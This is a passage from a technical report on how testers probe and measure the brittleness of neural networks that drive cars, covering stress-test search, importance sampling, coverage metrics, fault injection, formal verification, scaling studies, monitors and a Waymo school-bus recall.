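Suppose that at each of ten steps a pedestrian keeps walking with probability 0.9, pauses with probability 0.09 or turns back with probability 0.01. Suppose also that two series of steps lead to a crash. One has nine steps of walking and one turn back, so its probability is 0.9⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0039. The other has seven steps of walking and three pauses, so its probability is 0.9⁷ × 0.09³, or about 0.00035. The program would report the series with the turn back, which is about 11 times as likely.

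Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. Earlier versions of adaptive stress testing needed a new search for every starting position, but theirs could handle many starting positions together. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a neural network trained to choose the disturbances found failures more efficiently than a tree search, and that the failures it found were more likely to occur.

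Lee and colleagues also developed a version that compares a new system with an old one by searching for scenes in which only the new one fails. They used it on a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft, but it would also suit a carmaker that has retrained a network.

The crash rate depends on the combined probability of all possible failures, not just the most likely one. A search might find one series of events with a probability of one in a million per drive and miss 10,000 others with a probability of one in ten million each. Together, the missed ones would cause a crash in one drive out of a thousand.

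### Collisions that no driver could avoid

A program rewarded for causing crashes can simply put a pedestrian in front of the car when it is too late for it to stop. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observed that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

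Another remedy is to replay each collision with a reference driver. A UN regulation on automated driving, R157, describes a careful and competent human driver for this purpose. Say the car is doing 20 metres per second when a vehicle cuts in at 12. A reference driver who reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² closes the gap by 6 metres before braking and 5.3 metres while braking. A collision after a cut-in at 15 metres therefore counts against the system, and one after a cut-in at 10 metres does not. (The figures are illustrative.)

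*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a program that searches for collisions a reference driver would have avoided. It picks the surrounding vehicle best placed to cause a conflict and steers it towards the car being tested. In city scenes from nuScenes, the reference driver would have avoided 88.7 per cent of the collisions CARS produced, about twice the share for the best competing generator.

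The share of collisions that a safe driver would have avoided depends on the reference driver. Xiao and colleagues used three models of a safe driver. All three would have avoided 73.8 per cent of the collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2 per cent. For the remaining 24 per cent, the assessor's judgement of the driving system depends on the model chosen. The main model's share also fell to 57.5 per cent at roundabouts, where a reference driver that only brakes has fewer ways to avoid a collision.

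Such a filter can be too lenient, because it judges how the car reacts to a danger and may ignore how the car got into it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that a test should also consider behaviour that makes danger more likely, such as driving for a long time in another vehicle's blind spot.

### From hard scenarios to a crash rate

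A search produces far more crashes than normal traffic would, so its raw crash count is useless as a rate. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester makes dangerous events more common by a known factor and then gives each run a weight:

weight = probability of the run in normal traffic ÷ probability of the run in the test

crash rate ≈ sum of the weights of the runs that crashed ÷ number of runs

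Suppose one drive in 10,000 normally includes a hard cut-in, and the tester puts one into half of 1,000 simulated drives. The car crashes in 40 of the 500 drives with a cut-in and in none of the others. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 40 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or 8 crashes per million drives. In 1,000 ordinary drives, the tester would probably have seen no crashes.

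In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2023, several members of Liu's team applied this to whole streams of traffic. They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, and which move to make. Most moments of driving are not dangerous, so they trained the network only on the critical moments. On a simulated two-lane highway, ordinary simulation would have needed about 190 million drives of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent. Simulation with the trained traffic needed about 91,000, roughly a two-thousandth as many.

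The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as normal traffic, but it reduced the amount of simulation needed by a factor of only about 2,000. This is because the crashes had unequal weights, so a few of them dominated the sum. The researchers needed about 290 crashes to reach the precision that ordinary simulation, which counts every crash equally, reaches after about 30.

They also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic. After 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the city track, the estimates reached a precision that would take more than 20 million tests with ordinary traffic. The 20 million figure is calculated, because nobody could drive that many tests on a track.

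Later work has turned the method into a test for outside assessors. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu and colleagues describe a version that changes the behaviour of one vehicle at a time and leaves the rest of the traffic natural. They pair this crash-rate test with a driving test made up of known scenarios, such as following another car or responding to a cut-in. Neither test requires access to the driving system's internals. The paper cites research which found that over 90 per cent of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a test limited to rare events would miss many of the situations that lead to crashes.

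### When the exposure model is wrong

The weights come from an exposure model, which estimates how often each event occurs in normal traffic. In the worked example, the rate is between about 5.6 and 10.4 crashes per million drives when only statistical uncertainty is counted. But if hard cut-ins occur once in 2,000 drives instead of once in 10,000, the true rate is 40 per million. Running more simulations would narrow the range but not correct this error.

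In full traffic simulations, such errors multiply, because the probability of a drive is the product of the probabilities of the other drivers' actions at each step. If the model overstates ten of those probabilities by 20 per cent each, the weight is about six times too large.

The estimate can also be wrong if the car fails in scenes that the tester thought were safe. The 500 drives without a cut-in contained no crash, but that only rules out a crash rate above about 6,000 per million in such drives. The estimate of 8 per million assumes that they add almost nothing to the overall rate. A single crash in those 500 drives would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to roughly 2,000 per million. This is a serious weakness when testing a brittle network, because it may fail where a human driver would not expect danger.

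*TeraSim* (2025), a simulator built on the same method, uses records of real safety-critical events to set how often each kind of danger arises, so that the simulated accident rate matches the real one. This guards against exposure errors for dangers that already cause accidents, but not for scenes that people handle without trouble, such as the mailbox on the centre line that made PlanT 2.0 swerve. Those scenes wouldn't appear in the records, and if the simulator never generates them, they add nothing to the estimated accident rate.

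### How much of the operational design domain the tests cover

Scenario coverage is the share of a listed set of conditions that the tests include. An assessor might describe the operational design domain by weather, light, road type, traffic density and the kind of road user ahead, with four values for each, which gives 1,024 combinations. Testers often aim to cover every pair of values instead, and here 16 well-chosen tests are enough for that. But those 16 tests include only a quarter of the possible combinations of three values, so a car that fails only when it meets a cyclist in rain at night could pass all of them.

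Coverage also depends on how the assessor divides up the conditions. "Rain" can mean drizzle or a downpour, and a system that fails half the time in a given combination of conditions can still pass a single test run. A list of conditions also leaves out whatever its writers did not think of. Few writers would have included a construction site without its warning sign, the change that reduced TransFuser++'s score to zero. The 2023 highway experiment mainly varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so it covered little of the variation in weather or roadside objects.

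### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure how many lines of a program their tests execute. This is no use for a neural network, because almost any picture runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead, the small units that make up the network:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold *t* ÷ all neurons

Tian and colleagues used this measure in DeepTest, where they combined image changes to activate more neurons in driving networks. Other researchers developed finer versions. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes some that divide the range of each neuron's outputs in training into sections and count the sections that tests reach, and others that count outputs outside that range. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020)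 describes one adapted from ordinary software testing, which checks whether a change in one neuron affects a neuron in the next layer.

Neuron coverage figures are hard to interpret. In DeepXplore's experiments, the same 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits covered 57.7 per cent of the neurons in one network and 83.6 per cent in another. Reaching a target of 80 per cent would take very different amounts of testing for the two networks. Both figures also depend on the activation threshold above which a neuron counts as covered.

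*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a weak link between the two, so high coverage is little evidence that a network is robust. Shortcuts may be one reason. If every pedestrian in a test set stands on a painted crossing, the tests might activate every neuron without showing that the network relies on the paint to recognise them. The paper also describes surprise adequacy, which measures how much a test input differs from the training data. This is more useful for assessing brittleness, although an input can be unusual in ways that have nothing to do with driving.

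### Faults in the weights

In fault injection, testers deliberately damage part of a system and watch how the rest responds. Cosmic radiation or low voltage can flip bits in a computer's memory, so in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues changed single weights in two networks driving in the CARLA simulator. One was Learning by Cheating, a research model that drives by itself, and the other was openpilot's driver-assistance network.

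Learning by Cheating has about 21 million weights of 32 bits each, so there are roughly 680 million ways to flip a single bit. The researchers ranked the weights by how strongly each affects the network's accuracy, scored as (gradient × weight)². They then flipped two bits in one weight at a time, an error that ordinary memory protection can detect but not repair.

| Weights changed | Learning by Cheating: accidents | openpilot: hazards | openpilot: planner alerts |
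|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 at random | 5.9% | 2.6% | 19.8% |
| 500 most important | 12% | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| 50 most important | 14% | 22.7% | 4.0% |

A hazard here means the car followed another vehicle too closely or went well out of its lane. Openpilot's planner raises an alert and returns control to the driver when it cannot find a workable path. Faults in the most important weights caused more hazards but fewer of these alerts than random faults did, probably because they produced wrong plans that looked normal, while random faults more often produced output that made no sense. Openpilot had very few accidents in any of the tests.

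The researchers also tried limiting each neuron's output in Learning by Cheating to the range seen in fault-free driving. The accident rate fell from 100 per cent to zero for two faults in early and middle layers, but stayed at 100 per cent for a fault near the end of the network.

A flipped bit is a hardware fault, so these accidents are not cases of brittleness. But the experiment also tests whether the rest of the system catches a wrong output, which matters whether a damaged weight or an unfamiliar scene caused the error. An assessor could inject the mistakes of a brittle network directly, for example by deleting a cyclist from the object list for two seconds.

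### Proofs about small changes

Formal verification tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a defined set. The usual requirement is local robustness. For a picture *x* and a limit ε,

label(*x*′) = label(*x*) for every picture *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than ε

A proof covers every allowed alteration of a picture, while a test of a million altered pictures could still miss one that the network misclassifies. Most tools start with a range of values for each pixel and calculate the resulting ranges through every layer. For example, if one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is still above the highest possible score for every other label, the requirement holds.

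The ranges quickly become too wide because simple range arithmetic ignores how values depend on each other. For a pixel between 0.4 and 0.6, subtracting the pixel from itself gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0. Better tools track some of these dependencies. They also split the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, but the number of cases can double with every neuron they split.

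An annual competition gives a picture of what the tools attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its test problems, which include these:

| Task | Network | Inputs that the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | VGG-16, 138 million weights | changes to one pixel, up to changes to all of them |
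| Classifying tiny photographs | transformers with 2 or 3 layers, about 60% accurate | 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights, mostly of one bit | 1 to 15 brightness levels per pixel |
| Detecting objects | a cut-down YOLO detector, 52 × 52 pixels | small changes to the pixels |
| Recognising objects from a moving camera | 4 or 6 layers, 32 × 56 pixels | for example, a shift of 0.01 mm or a turn of 0.00025° |
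| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | ranges of positions and speeds |

These problems were set for the tools to attempt, and their inclusion does not mean that a proof was found. In a separate run on 60,000 problems with small image classifiers, the competition's winning tool found no answer within 1,000 seconds in 5 per cent of cases, and in 14 per cent for one of the networks. Those classifiers had been specially trained to make proofs easier. Even so, for a change of 8/255 per pixel, the better of two networks classified 57 per cent of the pictures correctly and was proven robust on only 35 per cent.

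The object detector in the table takes 8,112 input values. A single full-colour camera picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 6.2 million, and a driving network may receive several such pictures at once. The tools can also contain errors. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. The organisers note that computer rounding can change the result when an input lies very close to the boundary between two labels.

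### Why a pixel proof does not cover a new scene

In a picture of a pedestrian in a dark coat against a pale wall, the coat might have a brightness of 0.2 and the wall 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she takes a small step sideways, the pixels along the edge of her coat change by 0.5, or about 127 of the 255 brightness levels. A proof for changes of up to one level does not cover the new picture or a picture of a different street. It covers only pictures almost identical to the first, so the developer would need another proof for the next frame.

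A robustness proof also does not rule out shortcuts. A network that relies on painted crossings to detect pedestrians can be provably robust to small pixel changes, because the paint remains visible in every image the proof covers. A stable label does not guarantee safe driving either, since the car can still brake too late or follow a bad path.

Some problems in the competition are meant to represent more meaningful changes. The verifier treats an image generator and the network being tested as one large network, and proves a requirement for every image the generator can produce from a range of settings. In one problem, the settings control how far a written digit slants. In another, they include an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. Such a proof covers real variation in a scene only to the extent that the generator reproduces it accurately.

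Proofs are more useful when a network has few inputs and each has a clear meaning. The aircraft network has five, so a range of inputs corresponds to many similar encounters. A planner that receives a list of objects is closer to this case than an end-to-end model that receives pictures. A developer might prove that a small planner always brakes for a stationary object between 20 and 30 metres ahead in its lane, whatever its label. This would rule out one kind of brittleness in the planner, but the car would still depend on perception to put the object on the list.

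### A counterexample, a rate, a coverage figure or a proof

The methods differ most in what an assessor may conclude when the result is good:

| Method | What it delivers | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Search, including adaptive stress testing | scenes that end in a crash | this search, with this budget, found no crash |
| Importance sampling | a crash rate with a margin of error | the rate is low in traffic like that of the exposure model |
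| Scenario coverage | the share of listed conditions tested | the tests left no large gap in the list |
| Neuron coverage | the share of neurons activated | very little about safety |
| Fault injection | the share of faults that cause a hazard | the system tolerates these faults in these scenes |
| Formal verification | a proof, a counterexample or no answer | no failure exists within the stated limits |

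Drawing a conclusion from a bad result takes fewer assumptions than drawing one from a good result. If the simulator is realistic enough, one replayable crash that a careful driver would have avoided disproves a claim that the car handles such scenes. But the crash doesn't show how much the fault matters. If a search finds that the car swerves at mailboxes on the centre line, assessors still have to find out how often objects stand there.

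Developers will want to add the crashes they find to the training data. They should keep some of those crashes out of training, along with some entire kinds of scene. Otherwise, if a second search finds nothing, the network may only have fitted the crashes from the first.

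## Whether more data, different training or monitors reduce brittleness

A developer whose driving network fails in unfamiliar scenes can collect more recordings, choose or generate different ones, change the training method, or add a monitor without changing the network. Researchers have measured the effect of each approach, though often only in open-loop tests or on ordinary scenes.

### The case for scale

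The argument for more data rests on scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates a network's error to the amount of data or computing behind it:

error = floor + *b* × (hours of data)^(−*c*)

The exponent *c* sets how fast the part of the error above the floor shrinks as the training data grows. With *c* = 0.4, ten times the data removes about 60 per cent of that part and leaves the floor unchanged.

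In the largest published study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of manual driving by the company's safety drivers. The models received lists of road users, lanes and traffic lights instead of camera images, and predicted how the road users would move over the next 11 seconds. Their training error fell as a power law of the computing used to train them. The best use of ten times the computing was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

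The researchers then let the models drive in 30-second simulated scenes, chosen for variety and interest, in which some of the other road users could react. The number of failed scenes also fell towards a floor as computing grew. This is the best evidence that scale helps, because it comes from closed-loop tests. However, a scene also counted as failed if the car travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had, so fewer failures need not mean fewer collisions. Baniodeh and colleagues say their range of computing budgets was too narrow to establish a law for driving performance. They suspect that the floor comes partly from limited data and simple inputs. If so, a larger study might get below it.

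### Open-loop gains that closed-loop tests did not repeat

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a simple end-to-end model to plan a path for the next three seconds from a front-camera picture. They varied the training data from 16 to 8,192 hours of recordings, drawn from more than ten countries. They tested the model in regions where it had not trained, so it could not rely on having memorised them. The error at the end of the path followed the formula above with *c* of about 0.4, and was 0.91 metres with the full dataset.

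The researchers estimate that a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of data. A 5 per cent improvement, which is less than 5 centimetres, would take about 273,000. Their fitted curve suggests that even unlimited data would lower the error by only about 7 per cent. This limit depends partly on the network, since a version with a larger image-processing part reached the same error with about 3,000 hours.

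In closed loop the gains stopped much earlier. Naumann and colleagues tested their models on two simulated highways with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane. The average distance before the car left the road grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre. A larger planner did not help. The researchers attribute this partly to compounding errors.

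Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a similar split using about 30,000 hours of recordings. They also report that larger training sets helped their model combine what it had learned in new scenes. Several of the researchers work for the carmaker Li Auto.

| Study | Data | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
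| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours, lists of objects | error falls as a power law of computing | failures fall towards a floor |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours, camera | *c* ≈ 0.40, above a floor | no gain beyond 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | about 30,000 hours, cameras and lidar | *c* ≈ 0.19, no floor | no power law; safety gains slow down |

The two exponents do not show which model scales better, because only one of the formulas has a floor. No experiment explains why Waymo's models kept improving in closed loop, but several differences may have contributed. Waymo's models had over fifty times as much data as Nvidia's, and the researchers enlarged the models along with the data. The models' input was lists of objects, so unrealistic simulated pictures could not cause errors. The simulated car also generated 128 plans at each step and favoured the most typical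 one, which probably discards many odd plans.

All three closed-loop results are totals over a set of scenes, so they do not show whether failures in rare scenes became less common.

### Remembered places

Driving models score better on some tests partly because they trained on the same streets. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in NAVSIM lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the data again so that training and test scenes came from different parts of each city, and trained each model once on the original split and once on the new one. They then compared the two versions of each model on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The original training set often included other drives past the same places, while the new one included none.

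| Model | Score, original training set | Score, separate places | Plans that scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% → 10.6% |
| LTF (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% → 15.1% |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% → 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% → 30.1% |

Complete failures roughly doubled for two of the models, although the loss was only 3.4 to 6.1 points. Nearly all of DiffusionDrive's loss came from places that a training drive had passed, where it lost 6.9 points, compared with 0.7 elsewhere. DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw a map of their surroundings. With the original training set, DiffusionDrive's map of the road was as accurate for ground hidden from its sensors as for ground in view, which is only possible if the network remembers the place.

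A study by Löwens and colleagues, which Poh and colleagues cite, removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's score there, in a test that included artificially rendered views. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested DiffusionDrive and LTF on the original recordings, both lost about 11 points there. The network without sensors lost 3.3 points, so part of the drop is unrelated to recognising streets. The two studies used different models and different images, and it is still unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

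A robotaxi that stays in one district can benefit from memorizing its streets, until roadworks change the layout. In a safety case, a score from familiar streets therefore does not show how well the car will drive in a new district.

### New cities

Performance drops more when a model moves to another country. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, only on the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The distance error rose from 0.61 metres to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres, and planned collisions rose from 0.01 per cent to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent. Adapting the model during the test recovered between 10 and 36 per cent of the lost accuracy, depending on the district. These are open-loop results, and a network without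 cameras also does well on distance error.

Wayve makes much stronger claims. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes how one model drove in 90 cities on three continents without retraining, over more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving. The company had no earlier data from about 13 of the cities (14 per cent) and only sparse data from partners for another 47 per cent. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, now puts the number of cities above 500.

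When it moved from Britain to the United States, Wayve reported a fivefold improvement after 100 hours of American driving and a 40-fold improvement after a further 400, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. With no German data, the model performed three times as well in Germany as it had at first in the United States. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that performance in Japan doubled within a month on an internal company metric.

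Outsiders cannot check any of these figures, because Wayve's account of the tour gives no rate of takeovers or collisions, and the reports do not define "performance". If it means the distance between takeovers, a 40-fold improvement could be from 1 to 40 kilometres or from 100 to 4,000. Waymo, Nvidia and Li Auto also keep their data private, so nobody else can repeat their scaling studies, but their papers define what they measured. Wayve could make its claim testable by publishing takeovers per 1,000 kilometres for London and each new city.

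The German result fits the idea that variety matters more than volume. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that a model trained on 63,000 scenes from varied places was better at recognising complex scenes in an unfamiliar dataset than one trained on 200,000 scenes from a single area. However, neither model drove a car.

### Rare scenes, recorded or generated

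Zheng and colleagues tested whether a developer can improve a model's performance in rare cases by adding training examples of them. They picked two types of scene in which their model did badly and doubled the number of examples of each, while keeping the whole training set the same size. The path error in those scenes fell by 9.7 to 16.9 per cent, and with four times as many examples it fell by 22.8 to 32.9 per cent. On their general scaling curve, a 12 per cent improvement requires twice as much data of every kind, so a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen recordings did about as much for these scenes as two million more ordinary ones might have. The test was open-loop, and the method helps only with rare cases that the developer has already identified.

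Fleets record very few crashes, and drivers usually resolve a conflict before it leads to a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that, as a result, almost all the dangerous moments in the logs ended well. A model that learns from these logs what happens after a pedestrian steps out will predict that the pedestrian escapes unharmed.

Generated scenes can fill this gap. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, rebuilt 53 recorded scenes in three dimensions, inserted a vehicle or other road user on a threatening course and added an evasive path for the car to learn. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a feasible threat. Training on these scenes improved the plans of two end-to-end models in dangerous scenes, but how much of the gain carried over to closed-loop driving depended on the model. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turned ordinary single-camera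 videos into training scenes and found that they consistently improved closed-loop driving in rare events in AlpaSim. The size of the gain depended on how closely the added scenes matched the rare cases in the test. Generated data, much like Zheng and colleagues' extra recordings, thus seem to help with the kinds of failure that the developer anticipated.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions in a simulator and receives a reward or penalty for the outcome, so it learns from its own mistakes instead of recordings of good drivers. In self-play, copies of the same network also control the other cars.

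Self-play can replace recordings of local human driving when a planner moves to a new city. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on human driving in Boston, and it reached its goal in 42 per cent of simulated Singapore scenes. They then trained it further through self-play in simulated traffic on Singapore's street map. Each car received 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and a further penalty kept its behaviour close to the human driving from Boston. The planner's success rate rose to over 90 per cent.

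The gain is large and comes from closed-loop tests, but the scenes last only nine seconds, and success was measured only by whether the car got close to its goal in time. The simulator also gave the planner the positions of nearby vehicles and lanes, so the result doesn't show how well a car would recognize unfamiliar signs and road markings from camera images.

Self-play can also train a camera-based model. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a version of DrivoR trained this way scored 45.5 points on scenes that start from shifted positions, 7.1 more than the ordinary version. Beyond 10 million training steps, self-play beat both imitation and DAgger with a single learning car. The shifted starts test how well a car recovers from its own errors, which Gao and colleagues also improved by retraining a model on its own turns.

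The developers of Gigaflow, a self-play driving system, reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites this result as the motivation for building a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Gigaflow's figure comes from traffic made up of self-play drivers, which may be easier to predict than people.

As with recordings, adding more self-play brings diminishing returns, and training aimed at known failures can help more. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with a planner that had completed 100 billion steps of self-play. They went back to a moment before each failure, let the planner try again in a more cautious or more aggressive style, and trained it on the retries that succeeded. This improved its score in all eight kinds of traffic they tested, with 1 per cent as many steps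 as the original training.

### Training on altered pictures

Augmentation means altering the training pictures, such as by adding noise or fog, so that the network learns to cope with those changes. It often helps with little else. *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that image classifiers trained on one kind of distortion beat people on it but did very badly on others. For example, training on scattered black and white pixels did not help with evenly distributed noise. In Naumann and colleagues' driving experiment, altering the training pictures to match the simulator better did not increase the distance driven between failures.

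Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to mislead it, with the alterations recalculated as the network learns. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of this method on small photographs. An ordinarily trained network was 95 per cent accurate on unaltered photographs and about 4 per cent accurate under a strong attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 46 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87 per cent. A network trained against a weaker attack resisted that attack 95 per cent of the time but never resisted the stronger one. A carmaker would have to decide whether protection against a rare attack is worth more errors in ordinary traffic, though the trade-off could be quite different in a driving network.

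Broad pretraining on text and images has not removed brittleness either. SimLingo, which starts from a pretrained vision-language model, still lost 31 per cent of its successes on the routes that Gerstenecker and colleagues changed.

### Monitors, false alarms and misses

A runtime monitor checks the network's input or output while the car drives, without changing the network's weights. A false alarm occurs when the monitor signals a problem although the output is sound, and a miss occurs when it gives no signal although the output is dangerous.

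Even a low false-alarm rate adds up. Suppose a network makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, and a monitor that checks it once a second catches 90 per cent of such errors. If 0.1 per cent of the checks produce a false alarm, the car gets 3,600 false alarms in those 1,000 hours, one every 17 minutes, for an average of 0.9 correct ones. The developer can raise the threshold for an alarm, but the monitor will then miss more real errors. (The figures are invented.)

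An out-of-distribution detector estimates how far an input lies from the training data. A common method records the activity in one of the network's inner layers for many training pictures and raises an alarm when a new picture produces activity unlike any recorded. Simpler monitors, such as Tesla's detection of degraded camera visibility, check only for poor picture quality.

The detector can miss the same hazards as the network because it relies on features that the network learned. For example, a network may have learned to change lanes for the warning sign at a construction site, but never learned to represent the barriers behind it. Without the sign, the scene may produce the same activations in the network as an empty street, so the detector gives no warning and the car drives on. The detector may also give a warning for a new roadside advertisement that has no effect on the driving,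 because it measures only how unfamiliar a scene is, not how dangerous.

Another method is to run several copies of the network, trained from different random seeds, and raise an alarm when their outputs disagree. It works best where several rules fit the training data equally well, because the copies then learn different rules. If a shortcut fits the data better than the intended rule, every copy is likely to learn it. For example, they may all classify the road as clear because it has no painted crossing.

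Monitors have had modest results on driving data. The changed-explanation alarm that Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested missed about a third of the large changes of plan. Mammen and colleagues also tested whether their five models were more uncertain when they were wrong. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 50 per cent is no better than a coin toss. On questions from driving theory tests, the models scored between 49 and 57 per cent with clean pictures. On questions about objects in the scene, they scored between 52 and 67 per cent, but glare lowered one model from 65 to 52. That model's uncertainty therefore gave almost no warning of errors in glare, when a warning would be most useful. For Alpamayo 1.5, the warning signal became slightly stronger in glare. These models were answering questions, and a monitor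 of driving plans could do better or worse.

### Lidar, radar and a safe stop

Lidar and radar give a monitor information that the camera pictures lack. Radar, for example, measures speed directly and works in fog. How much a second sensor helps depends on whether its errors coincide with the camera's:

chance that both miss = (chance that the camera misses) × (chance that lidar misses when the camera does)

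If the camera and lidar systems each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, one pedestrian in a million is missed by both. If lidar instead misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the camera misses, one in 10,000 is missed by both, a hundred times as many.

Different types of sensor can still lead to errors at the same time, because one network often combines their signals and learns from the same drives. DiffusionDrive has lidar, yet its performance dropped more in new places than that of the camera-only LTF, although the two differ in other ways. TransFuser++ also has lidar, and it scored 0 on the routes with a wall across the road. A hand-written rule that brakes for any solid surface in the car's path would depend less on the training data, but spray or exhaust fumes might trigger it, and it would not brake for a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.

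When a monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a fallback. If a driver is supervising, the fallback can be a request to take over. A level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop. Braking gently at 3 m/s², it needs about 32 metres and 5 seconds from 50 km/h, and about 156 metres and 10 seconds from 110 km/h. The car still has to steer during that time, and it should not follow the plan that has just failed the check. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system in which a separate program proposes a recovery while the driving network stays unchanged, and a rule-based verifier filters the actions before they reach the controls.

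A stop can be dangerous in a motorway lane or on a level crossing, so a developer cannot simply set the monitor to trigger at the slightest sign of error. And if the monitor misses an error, the fallback never begins. When PlanT 2.0 swerved at the mailbox, for example, a monitor that checked only its inputs would not have caught the error, because the inputs were correct.

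## Investigations and recalls of cars on the road

Official investigations describe how driving systems have failed on public roads, in scenes that no tester designed. Most of the detailed documents come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Its defects office begins with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. A company that recalls vehicles must file a report on the defect and the remedy. For a self-driving car, the remedy is usually new software sent to the cars remotely. If NHTSA doubts that a remedy worked, it can open a recall query. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, looks for the probable cause of accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall.

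None of the recall reports discussed here contains the word "overfitting". They describe what the cars did and, at best, which step in the software's decision went wrong. They include no training data, test scores or weights, so readers can only judge whether overfitting, a design choice, human error or some mixture best fits the facts.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on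 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo described the cause in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software has features that keep a car from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. These features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, the error could happen in four steps:

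1. The car detected the school bus and slowed down or stopped for it.
2. Using the new predictions, the software concluded that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The software decided that the car should move out of the way.
4. The car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

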